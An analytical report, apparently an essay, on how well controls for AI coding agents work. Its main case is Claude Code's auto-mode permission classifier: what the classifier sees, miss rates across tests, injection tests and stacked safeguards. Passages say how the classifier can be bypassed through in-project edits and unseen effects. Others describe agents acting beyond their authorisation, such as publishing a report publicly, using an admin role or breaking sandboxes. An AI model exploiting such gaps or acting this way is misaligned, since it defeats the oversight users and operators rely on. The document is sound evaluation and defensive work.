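Private data can leave by a permitted channel too. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that strict network limits slowed its testers' attacks and made them less reliable. The testers could often still get passwords and other secrets out through the chat window, which has to stay open for the agent to be useful. NVIDIA gives no success rates, so the report doesn't show how much protection remained. NVIDIA advises keeping secrets out of the agent's environment altogether, which works for the email assistant's passwords but not for the mail it has to read.

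## Why does one control get different scores from different tests?

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the coding agent's actions in place of the user. Several groups have tested it, and the share of dangerous actions it missed ranged from 5.7% to 81%. In another test, no attack succeeded. These results can all be correct because the tests used different actions and different definitions of a dangerous action, and some measured the agent together with the classifier. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, so many people probably rely on it without having chosen it.

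### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes three routes an action can take. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, always go ahead. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because developers can inspect and undo them with version control. (Anthropic's documentation makes an exception for certain protected files.) Any other action, such as a shell command or web request, goes to the classifier unless a rule the user has written already covers it.

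The classifier works in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step, and its second verdict replaces the first. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. The miss rate therefore depends partly on how many interruptions Anthropic is willing to impose.

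The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the tools' outputs, which might contain injected text. As a result, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier may not be able to tell whose job it is. A separate probe scans the tools' outputs and warns the agent about likely injections. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands the decisions back to the user.

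### The results side by side

Anthropic ran its own tests in March 2026. It later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and Trajectory Labs, which tests models against prompt injection. Three other teams have published results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same requests on a newer version. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the gate's verdicts separately from the agent's behaviour.

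| Test | Who ran it | Date (2026) | Cases | Result, with 95% interval where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | Anthropic | March | 52 dangerous actions | 17% missed (9% to 30%) |
| Synthetic data leaks | Anthropic | March | 1,000 attempted leaks | 5.7% missed (4.4% to 7.3%) |
| Ordinary staff use | Anthropic | March | 10,000 tool calls | 0.4% blocked wrongly (0.3% to 0.5%) |
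| AmPermBench | Ji and colleagues | April | 142 unsafe actions | 81% missed (74% to 87%) |
| Flagged real sessions | Anthropic | May to June | Number not reported | 2.4% contained serious unrequested harm |
| Prompt injection | Trajectory Labs | July | 720 attempts per model, over 72 scenarios | 0% succeeded (upper bound 0.4% to 4%) |
| Adversarial actions | Apollo Research | Published August | Number not reported | 12% missed, then 7% after changes |
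| Calls that attackers need | Sharma and colleagues | September | 581 attacks | 12.7% allowed |
| AmPermBench, newer version | Yang and colleagues | November | 24 out-of-scope actions | 54% missed (35% to 72%) |

Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers adds one more figure, an 11% miss rate on commands chosen to be clearly dangerous.

### What the classifier never sees

The requests in AmPermBench involve routine operations work: deleting old branches (separate lines of work on a project's code), cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. For each request, an answer key lists the items the agent may change. In April, 142 of the 253 changes the agent made or attempted were to items that weren't on the list.

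| Route | Unsafe actions let through | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Edits inside the project | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| Reviewed by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| All | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

More than a third of the changes were edits that skipped the classifier. The benchmark keeps its records of jobs, services and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the file's record directly. Auto mode treats such an edit as routine coding, but here it had the same effect as deleting the file.

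The 81% is more relevant to a team that keeps live settings in its project folder, because an unsafe edit can do damage before anyone reviews it. If the folder holds only source code, the team can undo most bad edits, so the 70% is more relevant. The 70% is also the fairer comparison with Anthropic's 17%, which measures the classifier's own performance.

The classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it reviewed, missing the other 70%, and blocked 32% of the safe ones. On these requests, it did no better than blocking three actions in ten at random. The newer version blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of authorised ones, but with so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

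Ji and colleagues also ran the requests with permission checks off. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely without auto mode and 32.8% with it, a difference of about four tasks. If the two sets of runs are treated as separate samples, the interval for the difference extends from 8 percentage points worse with auto mode to 14 points better. But this measure understates how much harm a gate can prevent, because it counts only tasks that the agent completed. If auto mode blocks a harmful deletion and the agent then gives up, the task counts as a failure, just as it would if the deletion had gone through.

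Even a command that reaches the classifier can have effects that its text doesn't show. Wu and colleagues describe two cases in which auto mode, running with a different classifier model, allowed exactly the command the user had asked for. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote the project's source code, and in the other, a database update also deleted three tables. Auto mode would have a high miss rate on a test made up of such commands, however well the classifier judged what it could read.

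### What the user had authorised

In AmPermBench, there is no attacker, and the agent is trying to help but has to guess what an unclear request covers. Ji, Zhang and colleagues measured how often such guesses go wrong when no gate is present in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026). They gave five combinations of agent and model 2,208 versions of 69 kinds of operations task, varying only the wording of the request. The agents changed the wrong thing, or more than they needed to, in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted.

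As a share of all runs, the figure is 27% to 46%. This lower range includes runs in which the agent asked a question, refused or stopped without acting, which is often the right response to an unclear request. The higher range measures how reliable the agent's actions are when it does act. Both ranges come from the same experiment, so comparing one team's rate per action with another's rate per run could show a large difference where none exists.

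The agents did worst when the request didn't identify its target. When it named a unique object, 68% of the runs in which the agents acted were safe and correct, compared with 9% for the vaguest references. The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). A gate therefore can't rely on the agent to become more careful when a mistake would do more damage.

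It is harder to say how many of these guesses a gate should stop. Ji and colleagues describe AmPermBench's answer key as a mechanical application of the limits in each request. Yang and colleagues dispute this. They tested the permission checkers in three coding agents, including Claude Code, and recorded 143 out-of-scope actions. Of these, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' earlier outputs. For example, some requests ask the agent to clean up "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets without saying whose. The answer key permits only the user's own jobs, but the checker can't enforce that limit without being given it.

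This doesn't excuse all the misses, because a careful reviewer who wasn't sure whose jobs they were could block the action and ask. Anthropic's own instructions set that standard by treating anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic gives the example of auto mode blocking a deletion after a vague request to "clean up old branches", but in AmPermBench, 17 of the 22 out-of-scope branch changes went through.

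To see how much the missing rules mattered, Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating which kinds of items the agent could change, and whose. They then reran the classifier on the same recorded actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 16 of 24 to 2 of 24, and its false alarms fell from 42% to 2%. These results are a best case, because the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, and real users would write incomplete or mistaken ones. When the agent repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentences, it proposed no out-of-scope actions, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

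Replacing the classifier with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, also reduced misses on the original requests, from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But Opus 5.5 had refused to answer every second-stage question, and auto mode treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

### How the cases were chosen

Anthropic took its 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. These actions are valuable because they are mistakes a real agent made, but they include only mistakes that somebody noticed. If employees and the classifier both miss subtle mistakes, the classifier's miss rate across all dangerous actions would be higher than 17%. The sample is also so small that the miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30% (the Wilson interval for about nine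 misses in 52).

The 1,000 synthetic cases are all attempts to send private data somewhere it shouldn't go. The intervals for the 5.7% and 17% miss rates don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. However, generated cases may resemble one another, which would make the true interval for the 5.7% rate wider. Leaks are probably easier to judge, because sending passwords to an unknown address is suspicious whatever the user asked for, while deleting a branch is fine if the user wanted it deleted.

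Anthropic found that when the classifier missed an overeager action, it had usually identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. AmPermBench consists entirely of cases where consent is unclear. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of clear dangers and 70% of those where consent is unclear. Its miss rate would be 5% on a test of clear dangers, 18% if consent were unclear in a fifth of the cases, and 70% if it were unclear in all of them. The same classifier could therefore produce miss rates close to all three reported ones.

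Apollo Research chose its cases to find weaknesses. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that the classifier had missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved version caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the original miss rate was 12%, the new rate would be about 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%).

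The published fall from 12% to 7% combines these held-out attacks with the ones Anthropic had seen. The held-out result is better evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks. But Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks Apollo used, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. With 100 cases, a 7% miss rate would have an interval of about 3% to 14%, which includes the original 12%. With 1,000 cases, it would be about 6% to 9%. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the changes increased false alarms.

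These improvements make it hard to compare tests from different months. In March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by November it ran on Sonnet 5. On AmPermBench, the miss rate among actions the classifier reviewed fell from 70% in April to 54% in November. The uncertainty interval for that 16-point difference runs from 4 points worse to 37 points better, so the newer classifier may not be better. Yang and colleagues also had the classifier judge the same 24 actions three times. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so the miss rate ranged from 42% to 67% across repeats of the same test.

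The agent clearly did change. On the same 128 requests, the number of out-of-scope actions that reached the classifier fell from 91 to 24, and the number that got past it fell from 64 to 13. Most of that improvement came from the agent proposing fewer bad actions, which would benefit a user even if the classifier had stayed the same.

### A perfect score with almost nothing to stop

The Trajectory Labs result looks the most impressive. Trajectory Labs tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each on each of three models in auto mode: Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. No attack succeeded in stealing data, committing fraud or doing similar harm. The 95% upper bound on each model's true attack success rate is about 0.4% if all 720 attempts on that model are independent, and about 4% if only the 72 scenarios are.

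But Anthropic also reports that, with no gate, attacks on the same models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which matches two successes in 2,160 attempts. If auto mode did nothing and attacks kept succeeding at that rate, there would still be about a one in seven chance of seeing no successes in another 2,160 independent attempts. By the sample-size formula used earlier for phishing trials, it would take about 12,000 attempts with the gate on and as many with it off to show that even a perfect gate helps.

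So the test is good evidence that these models resist attacks of this kind when running in auto mode, but it provides almost no evidence about what the gate adds. Even if auto mode had clearly helped, the test couldn't have shown how much of the benefit came from the classifier and how much from the probe that scans tool outputs, because auto mode includes both.

The attacks may also have been weak against these models, since Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older one, Claude Opus 4.7. The stronger of Gray Swan's automated attackers usually succeeded against Opus 5 without probes, so a test using it would have included attacks that succeed unless the gate stops them.

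Trajectory Labs' results for OpenAI's Codex allow a more informative comparison. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% when it used its own automated reviewer, a relative reduction of 69%. OpenAI's gate is the only one that this test showed to be stopping a substantial share of attacks. A buyer who compared only the results with a gate would probably conclude that Anthropic's is better, because attacks succeeded 0% of the time with Anthropic's gate and 5.83% with OpenAI's.

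Auto mode may well contribute more in other settings. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 got a perfect score in 129 browser scenarios only with auto mode on, which suggests that some attacks succeed without it.

Sharma and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the gate without needing an attack to fool the agent. They used AgentDojo, whose standard attack no longer worked on their undefended agent, so a low attack success rate with a gate would not have shown whether the gate worked. They put each tool call in the agent's system prompt so that the agent would propose it, then recorded whether auto mode, the gate, allowed it. In 74 of 581 attacks, auto mode allowed every call the attacker needed.

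A system can stop every attack even if its gate allows 12.7% of them, because an attack must first fool the agent and then get past the gate. The 12.7% indicates how much protection would remain if the agent were fooled. Four other defences using the same model allowed fewer attacks, 16 to 46 of 609, but refused more legitimate work. Of the same 316 calls that the agent was entitled to make, they refused 17 to 102, while auto mode refused 4 to 8.

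A control's average score against a fixed set of attacks is also a poor guide to whether a determined attacker can find one that works. In August, Willison (2026) drew attention to an attack on auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported that it worked 80% of the time. Rehberger was looking for a weakness and reported the one he found, so his figure doesn't estimate how often attacks in general get past auto mode.

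### Harm in flagged sessions

Of these tests, only Anthropic's comparison of real sessions looks at harm to people doing their own work. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for how severe the harm was and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity score of at least 7, the level of deleting rows from a live database. The gap between the two modes appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

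This evidence is observational, so the users' choice of mode could explain the gap. Auto mode was still optional, and Anthropic had advised against using it in place of careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have kept manual approval for work in which a mistake would count as serious. Manual sessions could then contain more serious harm even if the two modes were equally good at preventing it.

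Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one mode seem safer when both are equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode could get more flags if a dangerous command sometimes triggers one even when the classifier blocks it. The bias could also favor manual mode, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

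One likely bias works against auto mode, because its sessions tend to run longer without interruption and so give the agent more chances to do harm. A comparison per action might therefore favour auto mode more than the published figures do. On balance, the result makes it less likely that auto mode is much worse than ordinary manual approval, but it can't show that switching modes would cut serious harm by more than half.

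On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Anthropic could get a better estimate by comparing serious harm across all sessions before and after that date, with Enterprise customers as a reference group. This would remove much of the bias from users choosing their own mode.

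## Does a measured reduction hold in deployment and when controls are combined?

Anthropic warns against taking the 7% miss rate from Apollo Research's attacks on auto mode as the rate on real traffic. The same caution applies to any measured reduction, because it describes one version of an agent, with particular tools and settings, under particular attacks. The owner of the email assistant may know how well a filter did in a test, but still has to work out whether it will do as well in deployment and how much a second control would add.

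### What changes between test and use

Models differ greatly in how often they do what a control is meant to stop. In Anthropic's tests with a weakened sandbox, the share of scenarios in which a model used resources outside the sandbox ranged from 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 to 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

The model inside a control can change too. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested several language models as judges on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which they should have blocked. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560. The older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in one run and 38 in another that presented the cases differently. Between those runs, its false alarms rose from 6 to 76 of 379 harmless actions. A newer judge can therefore miss more, and the instructions and format around a judge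 can matter as much as the model.

An owner may not know that the model has changed. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of cases, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of the 50, the only sign was a field in the log that named the model. The owner has to record the model's name on every call to catch this, and rerun the same tests when the name changes.

The number of requests a classifier blocks doesn't show how well it works. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2's safety classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1's, and that Anthropic considers the two sets equally robust. Fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more harmful requests getting through. Running both versions on the same labelled requests would show which.

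A measured miss rate may no longer apply when an agent gets new tools. The rules in Yang's study look for 174 patterns in the text of an action. They missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two sets of cases, but 52.9% (46 of 87) in a third set about cloud accounts, databases and similar systems, which the rules weren't written for. No attacker had tried to evade them. If the owner of the email assistant connects it to cloud storage, the owner needs new tests of dangerous actions there. A log of live actions that use untested tools would show how much of the agent's activity the original test didn't cover.

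As the tests of auto mode showed, a miss rate also depends on the mix of attacks:

expected miss rate in use = sum over kinds of attack of (share of that kind in use × miss rate for that kind)

Yang's rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions overall because cloud cases made up only 16% of them. If cloud cases made up half, the rules would miss about 30%. The owner could find the real mix by labeling a random sample of live traffic, including actions the control allowed. A sample of only blocked actions would leave out the kinds of attack the control tends to miss.

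Users also change their settings. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 5% of Claude Code's active command-line users let any shell command run without approval. Another 43% had rules that allowed programs such as Python, which can do nearly anything a shell command can. The share of users with a hand-written rule for shell commands was growing by about one percentage point a week. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, but they apply again when a user switches back to manual approval. A vendor that tests an approval gate on its default settings should therefore also record how many real sessions use them.

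### Attackers who change route

Suppose a filter cuts the success rate of email attacks from 40% to 10% but doesn't scan calendar invitations, where 25% of attacks succeed. With 1,000 attempts a year, all by email, the filter reduces successful attacks from 400 to 100, or by 75%. If half of the attempts move to invitations, 175 succeed, and the reduction is 56%. If they all move, 250 succeed, and the reduction is 38%.

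Attackers who know both success rates have good reason to switch away from email once the filter is on. Some won't know the rates or won't bother to switch, so the static result still has some value. But against an attacker who can choose the channel freely, no email filter can reduce the success rate below 25%.

If attackers moved to routes the filter doesn't protect, its alarms would fall, and the owner might conclude that the filter had deterred them. To tell whether attackers have stopped or moved, the owner needs to count attempts on the unprotected routes too, for example by scanning a sample of old invitations for hidden instructions.

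An agent can switch to a different way of doing a task even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A control that blocks a safe method could also lead an agent to try an unsafe one, so a test should let the agent continue after a block and check what it does next.

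### When two layers miss the same attacks

Companies often stack controls in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If the first layer misses a share p₁ of attacks, then:

missed by both = p₁ × (share of the first layer's misses that the second layer also misses)

If the second layer does just as well on those attacks as on all the others, the last term is its ordinary miss rate, p₂, and the combined miss rate is p₁ × p₂. This is what it means for the layers to fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that judge the same inputs:

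missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses, which is zero if they fail independently.

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, a person and the classifier judged the same dangerous commands. People missed 86.4% and the classifier missed 11.0%, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 9.5%. Both missed 110 of the 1,053, or 10.4% (correlation ρ ≈ 0.09).

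The gap looks small because the classifier missed only 11.0% of the commands, which left little room for a bigger one. The share that people caught is more informative. They caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If the two had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116, so as a second layer they caught less than half as many as their overall catch rate suggests.

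Layers can fail together because some attacks are harder to recognise. Suppose two layers each miss 2% of easy attacks and 38% of hard ones, and half of the attacks are hard. Each layer misses 20% overall, so multiplying the two rates gives 4% for attacks that get past both. But even if the layers are independent within each kind of attack, 7.2% of attacks get past both, and almost all of those are hard ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an attack written in transliterated Telugu, which gets past both a model's input filter and its output filter if neither can read it.

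According to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a key unanswered question is whether an agent's layers fail independently enough to provide real assurance. Yang's results suggest that this depends on what the layers are made of.

| Layers | Both or all miss, if independent | Both or all miss, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one Claude judge | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two Claude judges | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
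| Three Claude judges | 0.2% | 4.6% (26 of 560) |

The third judge caught only three of the 29 dangerous actions that the other two had missed. Using a model from a different vendor didn't noticeably reduce the overlap, since a DeepSeek model's misses overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with one another.

Improving a layer doesn't necessarily improve the stack either. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. So a buyer choosing a control to add should ask what it catches that the existing controls miss.

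The result for fixed rules is encouraging but limited. Seven shared misses are too few to establish that the rules and the judges fail independently, and their misses overlapped considerably more on another team's set of risky commands. Yang's cases also didn't include an attacker who adapts. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them and then try to fool the judge.

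A judge's miss rate also depends on how often human reviewers refuse the actions it refers to them. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if reviewers refuse all 47 and 9.8% if they refuse none. If they refused 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the miss rate would be 8.7%.

Adding a layer reduces misses but increases false alarms, because any one layer can block a harmless action. If two layers have false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂ and their false alarms are independent, together they block 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) of harmless actions. Two layers at 5% each would block 9.75%.

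Even these formulas can fail for a real stack, because one layer may change what the next one receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven jailbreak defences around older open-weight models. They estimated from the separate layers that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. They also underestimated how many attacks would succeed in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The owner should therefore test the assembled stack, and let an adaptive attacker attack all the layers at once.

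### Choosing controls under a budget

An attack-defence tree is a diagram with an attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it underneath. Some branches are alternatives, and others are steps that the attacker must all complete. Defenders attach each control to the steps it makes harder, then recalculate how easy the goal is to reach.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, built such trees for a hospital assistant. They scored each step for ease of attack with part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale for software flaws. The tree uses the highest score among alternatives, because the attacker will pick the easiest, and the lowest score among steps that must all succeed. In the prompt-injection tree, the attacker must first gain access to the prompt, perhaps through a hijacked account or device, and then make the injection work.

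| Controls | Gaining access | Making the injection work | Whole path | Cost level (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | None |
| Protect users' devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 3 |
| Protect every access route | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 2 to 3 |
| Prompt guardrails only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1 to 3 |
| Protect every access route and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 2 to 4 |

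The tree accounts well for attackers switching routes. Protecting users' devices makes attacks through them much harder (a score of 1.62), but the score for gaining access falls only to 2.84 because an attacker can hijack an account instead.

The result for human approval is less convincing. Approval lowers the score for the injection step but leaves the whole path at 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a useful warning against duplicating protection, but it follows from their rule of scoring a path by its lowest-scoring step. If an attacker had a 50% chance of gaining access and then a 40% chance of making the injection work, the overall chance would be 20%, and if approval halved the second chance, the overall chance would halve too. When chances are multiplied this way, approval helps even if access is already the harder step.

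Nagaraja and Bahsi also assume the effect of each control. They represent human approval by changing one entry in the scoring formula from "no user interaction" to "user interaction required", which lowers the injection score by 27% no matter who the approver is. In experiments, the share of dangerous requests that people refused ranged from 14% among Anthropic's testers to 76% among Hossain and colleagues' volunteers who saw the most informative prompt.

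Nagaraja and Bahsi compare four sets of controls but don't search for the best set at every budget. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) calculates the full trade-off between the defender's spending and the cost of the cheapest attack. In one version of its example, a theft of money, the cheapest attack costs 80 units if the defender spends nothing, 90 if the defender spends 20, and 140 if the defender spends 50. The first 20 units of defensive spending therefore raise the attacker's cost by only 10. But the case study leaves out uncertainty in the costs, and different costs could change which purchase is best.

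The measured ranges are wide enough to change which control looks better. Suppose the owner of the email assistant can afford either a filter or an approval gate, and 400 thefts a year would succeed with neither. A filter that stops 75% leaves 100 thefts. A gate that stops 76% leaves about 97, so the gate would come out narrowly ahead in a tree that used that value. A gate that stops 14% leaves about 346, which is far worse than the filter. The filter's effect is also uncertain, but it leaves only 188 thefts even at 53%, the low end of the interval in the earlier worked example. The filter is therefore the safer choice unless the owner has evidence that users will read the approval prompts carefully. Running the tree with a low and a high value for each control would reveal such reversals. The tree also maps the remaining routes, which is useful even when nobody trusts the numbers.

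### Evidence from live use

Regression tests can check controls before anyone suffers a loss. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, recommends automatically running a fixed set of attacks after every model update, prompt change or reconfiguration, and having people investigate only the meaningful differences in the results. The comparison should cover individual attacks as well as the average, because an improved control can start to miss attacks it used to catch, as auto mode did. A fixed set of attacks still has the limits of any static test.

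A canary attack is a harmless imitation of an attack, planted in the live system. The owner of the email assistant could send users a message with a hidden instruction to forward a meaningless code to an address the owner controls. If the code arrives, every layer has failed to stop the attack under users' real settings and with their real tools. A 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% requires about 260 canaries before a change and 260 after it. Canaries measure only the attacks and routes that the owner thought to include.

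Near-miss logs record harmful actions that a control stopped. Anthropic published three such cases from its own staff's use of auto mode in 2026, including the attempt to post a report publicly. In another, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. These cases are good evidence that auto mode stops some serious mistakes in real work. They can't show what share it stops, because a log of blocked actions leaves out the harmful actions that weren't blocked.

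A count of blocks is weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block by the classifier, and treats this as a sign that auto mode is effective. It may be, but in Anthropic's March test, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. At that rate, if errors are independent, about 10% of sessions with 26 tool calls would contain a block even if no agent did anything dangerous. Someone would have to review a sample of the blocked actions to find out how many should have been blocked.

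The overlap between two detectors' catches can be used to estimate how many dangerous commands both missed. This method assumes the detectors are independent, so its estimate is too low when they tend to catch the same commands, as they did in Anthropic's experiment. Of 1,053 dangerous commands, people caught 143 and the classifier caught 937, including 137 (96%) of the 143 that people caught. Suppose the owner had only the logs and didn't know the total. If the classifier caught 96% of all dangerous commands, its 937 catches would imply a total of about 978. People and the classifier together caught 943, so the owner would estimate that both missed about 35, when they actually missed 110.

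A staged rollout gives a control to some users before others, which creates a temporary comparison group. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it changed Claude Code's default for some plans but not for Enterprise customers. In October it announced a similar change for most Claude apps. But customers on different plans do different work, so a difference in harm between them might not be due to the control. Choosing the early users at random within each plan would remove that problem.

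Random assignment doesn't help much when losses are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 ends in a serious loss and a control halves that rate. A trial would need about 630,000 sessions with the control and as many without it to have a 90% chance of detecting the reduction. A large vendor could run that many in days or weeks. A company with 1,000 users, each running one session per working day (250 a year), would need about five years and would have replaced the model many times by then.

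A small company's lack of known losses is also weak evidence that its controls work. After 50,000 sessions with no detected losses, the 95% upper bound on the rate of detected losses is about 6 per 100,000 sessions. If the company notices only one loss in ten, the bound on actual losses is about 60 per 100,000. Combining records from many companies would help. However, Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that no large long-term study yet compares incident rates between organisations that use specific technical standards for agents and those that rely on broader governance.

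## How could confidence in a control be graded?

The owner of the email assistant might have a vendor's test of a filter, an audit report, some results from canary attacks and an entry in a threat catalogue. A grade could summarise how much confidence this evidence justifies. It would be most useful if it separated the size of the control's effect from the certainty of the evidence, as medical reviewers do when they assess treatments. Most security schemes grade something else, such as how thoroughly an assessor examined the control.

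### What existing schemes grade

Many medical guideline panels rate evidence with GRADE, a system with four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. "High" means the assessors are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means the true effect is probably substantially different. Assessors start with study design, rating randomised trials above observational studies. They then lower the rating for problems such as bias or small samples, and sometimes raise it. The rating is separate from the size of the effect, so there can be high-certainty evidence that a drug hardly works.

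Assessors using GRADE also rate each outcome separately. Knowing which patients received a drug could bias doctors' judgment of who had a stroke much more than a count of deaths. Similarly, if an unreliable model judged the email assistant's summaries, a test could provide strong evidence about whether bank messages reached an outside mailbox but weak evidence about whether an injection distorted the summary. Expert opinion isn't a category of evidence in GRADE, because an opinion is an interpretation of other evidence. A control's inclusion in a threat catalogue would therefore add very little confidence that it works.

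Security assessors more often grade the effort behind an assessment. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, which accompanies an older edition of the institute's assessment procedures, describes three methods (examining, interviewing and testing), each with several levels of depth and coverage. At the basic level, an assessor of the email assistant's approval gate would watch a representative sample of messages to see whether the gate appears to hold them. At the comprehensive level, the assessor would watch a much larger sample and analyse the mechanism in detail. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) says the purpose of such work is not to produce "simple pass/fail results". But the depth of an assessment doesn't show how well the control works, since a very thorough assessor may find that users approve everything.

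Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating security products, has seven levels of assurance, most of which specify how capable an attacker the product must resist. At level 1, evaluators mainly check that a product works as its documentation describes. At levels 2 and 3, they test whether it resists attackers with "basic" attack potential. This rises to "enhanced-basic" at level 4, "moderate" at level 5 and "high" at levels 6 and 7. Buyers of controls for AI agents also need to know what kind of attacker a control was tested against, because the results of fixed and adaptive attacks differ so much. However, none of the seven levels requires evaluators to measure how often attacks succeed or how much legitimate work the product blocks.

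MITRE's approach to conventional systems has the opposite gap, because it grades how well a control works but not how certain that grade is. Assessors use the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Scoring Rubric* to rate a security product's protection against each technique in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks, as minimal, partial or significant. A product earns "significant" if it covers most of the technique and acts within seconds or a few minutes. The rubric directs assessors to study real examples of each technique, but it doesn't require them to run an attack, and it leaves part of the scoring to their discretion. The score doesn't show whether it is based on a controlled experiment or on the product's manual.

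A score can also be precise and repeatable without measuring how well a control works. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) calculates the "mitigation strength" of a project's controls by applying fixed rules to the files in its code repository. Anyone who reruns the rules should get the same score, but the files mostly show that a control is present. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that static analysis of code can't establish how a closed agent behaves when it runs.

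OWASP's *AISVS*, a verification standard for AI security, sorts its requirements into levels. Level 1 contains baseline controls for every AI application, and level 2 adds controls for systems that handle sensitive data. These levels help a developer decide which controls to install, but they don't show how many attacks the controls stop. OWASP's maturity model, SAMM, rates an organisation's whole security programme, so its ratings are an even less direct measure of how well a single control works.

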